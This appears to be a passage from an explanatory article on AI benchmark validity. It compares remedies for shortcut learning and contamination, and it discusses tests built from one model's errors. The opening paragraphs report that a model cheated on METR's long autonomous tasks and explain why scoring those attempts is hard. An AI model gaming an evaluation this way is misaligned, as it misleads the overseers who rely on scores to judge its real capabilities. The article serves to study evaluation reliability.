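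None of the three ways to score the cheating attempts is clearly right. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people eight hours or more, so losing a few of them makes the estimate very uncertain.

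METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and OpenAI's scores for the model on other benchmarks to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Those scores could have similar problems if the model also cheated on the other benchmarks.

### What each remedy excludes

No single remedy deals with every unintended route. The table compares six.

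| Remedy | What it excludes or reveals | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired items | Success that comes from always giving the usual answer | Associations that the edit does not touch | Making and checking every edit |
| Worst-group accuracy | Failures that a high average hides | Groups that nobody has defined | Labelling the context of every item |
| Blind baseline | Questions that a model can answer without the relevant information | Whether the model uses that information when it has it | One more run of the test |
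| Private test | Memorised items and training aimed at the test | Associations that also hold in the private items | Outsiders can't inspect the questions |
| Check of the stated rule | Unintended rules, including ones nobody expected | Routes that the model does not describe | Expert reading of every rule |
| Many test inputs per rule | Rules that work on only some inputs | Rules that work on all the inputs generated | A program that can generate new items |

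A blind baseline takes the least work of these, and it quickly shows whether a benchmark has a serious problem. Paired items give stronger evidence about a particular association but take far more work. The Princeton researchers who tested worked examples had to discard nearly half of their edited pictures. Worst-group accuracy can be unreliable when conflicting cases are rare. In a group of only 20 pictures, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent by chance.

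Keeping a test private doesn't stop a model from relying on associations. If a model uses snow to recognize polar bears, a new photograph of a polar bear on snow is as easy for it as an old one. Privacy also depends on who has access to the test. Epoch AI states that OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath, and Fodor reports that OpenAI had at least some of the solutions. He found it unclear how OpenAI had used them in developing o3.

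Of these remedies, only reading the stated rules can reveal an unintended route that no one had already suspected. This is slow and requires judgement. When four members of Beger's team independently classified 192 rules, each pair agreed on about 85 per cent of them on average. The researchers know of no reliable way to automate the work.

Testing the same rule on many inputs is easier to automate. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their new puzzles ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 per cent of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2 per cent.

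Extra grids help distinguish a model that has found the right rule from one that uses a shortcut. Suppose the first model errs on one grid in 20, while the second uses a shortcut that works on two grids out of three. The first solves a single grid 95 per cent of the time and the second 67 per cent, so one success multiplies the odds that a model has found the right rule by only 1.4. If errors are independent, the first solves all ten grids about 60 per cent of the time and the second about 1.7 per cent, so solving all ten multiplies the odds by about 35.

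The stricter score can also mislead, because the model with the right rule still fails 40 per cent of the time. Some of Qwen's failures may also be slips. Faulty puzzles are less likely to explain most of them, because at least one of the models solved all ten grids in 68.9 per cent of the puzzles. A model could also solve all ten grids with a shortcut. In the original ConceptARC, Claude found the bottom shape in a stack by choosing the colour that filled its area least densely. Beger and colleagues note that this rule would also have worked on the task's other test grids.

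More worked examples may also leave fewer rules that fit. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it did so in 58.3 per cent. Many partial rules probably fit the three examples, although a small network may also need more examples to learn a puzzle at all.

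### Tests built from one model's errors

Some researchers collect the items that a current model gets wrong and use them as a test. This finds real weaknesses quickly, but the test can misjudge the next model. Suppose that models A and B are each wrong on 10 of every 100 questions in a large collection, and that a test contains only the questions A got wrong. A scores zero if it repeats its answers, whereas B scores

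$$1-P(\text{B wrong}\mid\text{A wrong})$$

If the two models' errors are unrelated, B scores 90 per cent. If B also makes half of A's errors, it scores 50 per cent. B looks much better than A in both cases, although the two models are equally accurate on the whole collection. This is because the test measures how many of A's errors B shares and leaves out the questions that only B gets wrong.

The size of this effect depends on how similar the models are. SpuriVerse was built from GPT-4o's errors, but other models from the same period also scored below chance on it, so they shared many of GPT-4o's weaknesses. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 failed on most of the altered riddles and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on few, so Gemini would do well on a test built from Claude's errors.

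Developers can make the problem worse by using such a test as a target. Training a new model on the kinds of question that misled the old one may correct those errors but not its others. The score would then rise faster than the model's reliability in ordinary use.

One alternative is to write items by a fixed procedure without looking at any model's answers, as CounterCount did. Such a test will contain more items that current models already get right, so it may stop distinguishing between good models sooner. Another alternative is to search for each model's weaknesses separately. Ma and colleagues first asked each model their questions without the picture and kept only those it got wrong. This adapts the test to each model's associations, but the models then answer different sets of questions, which makes their scores harder to compare.
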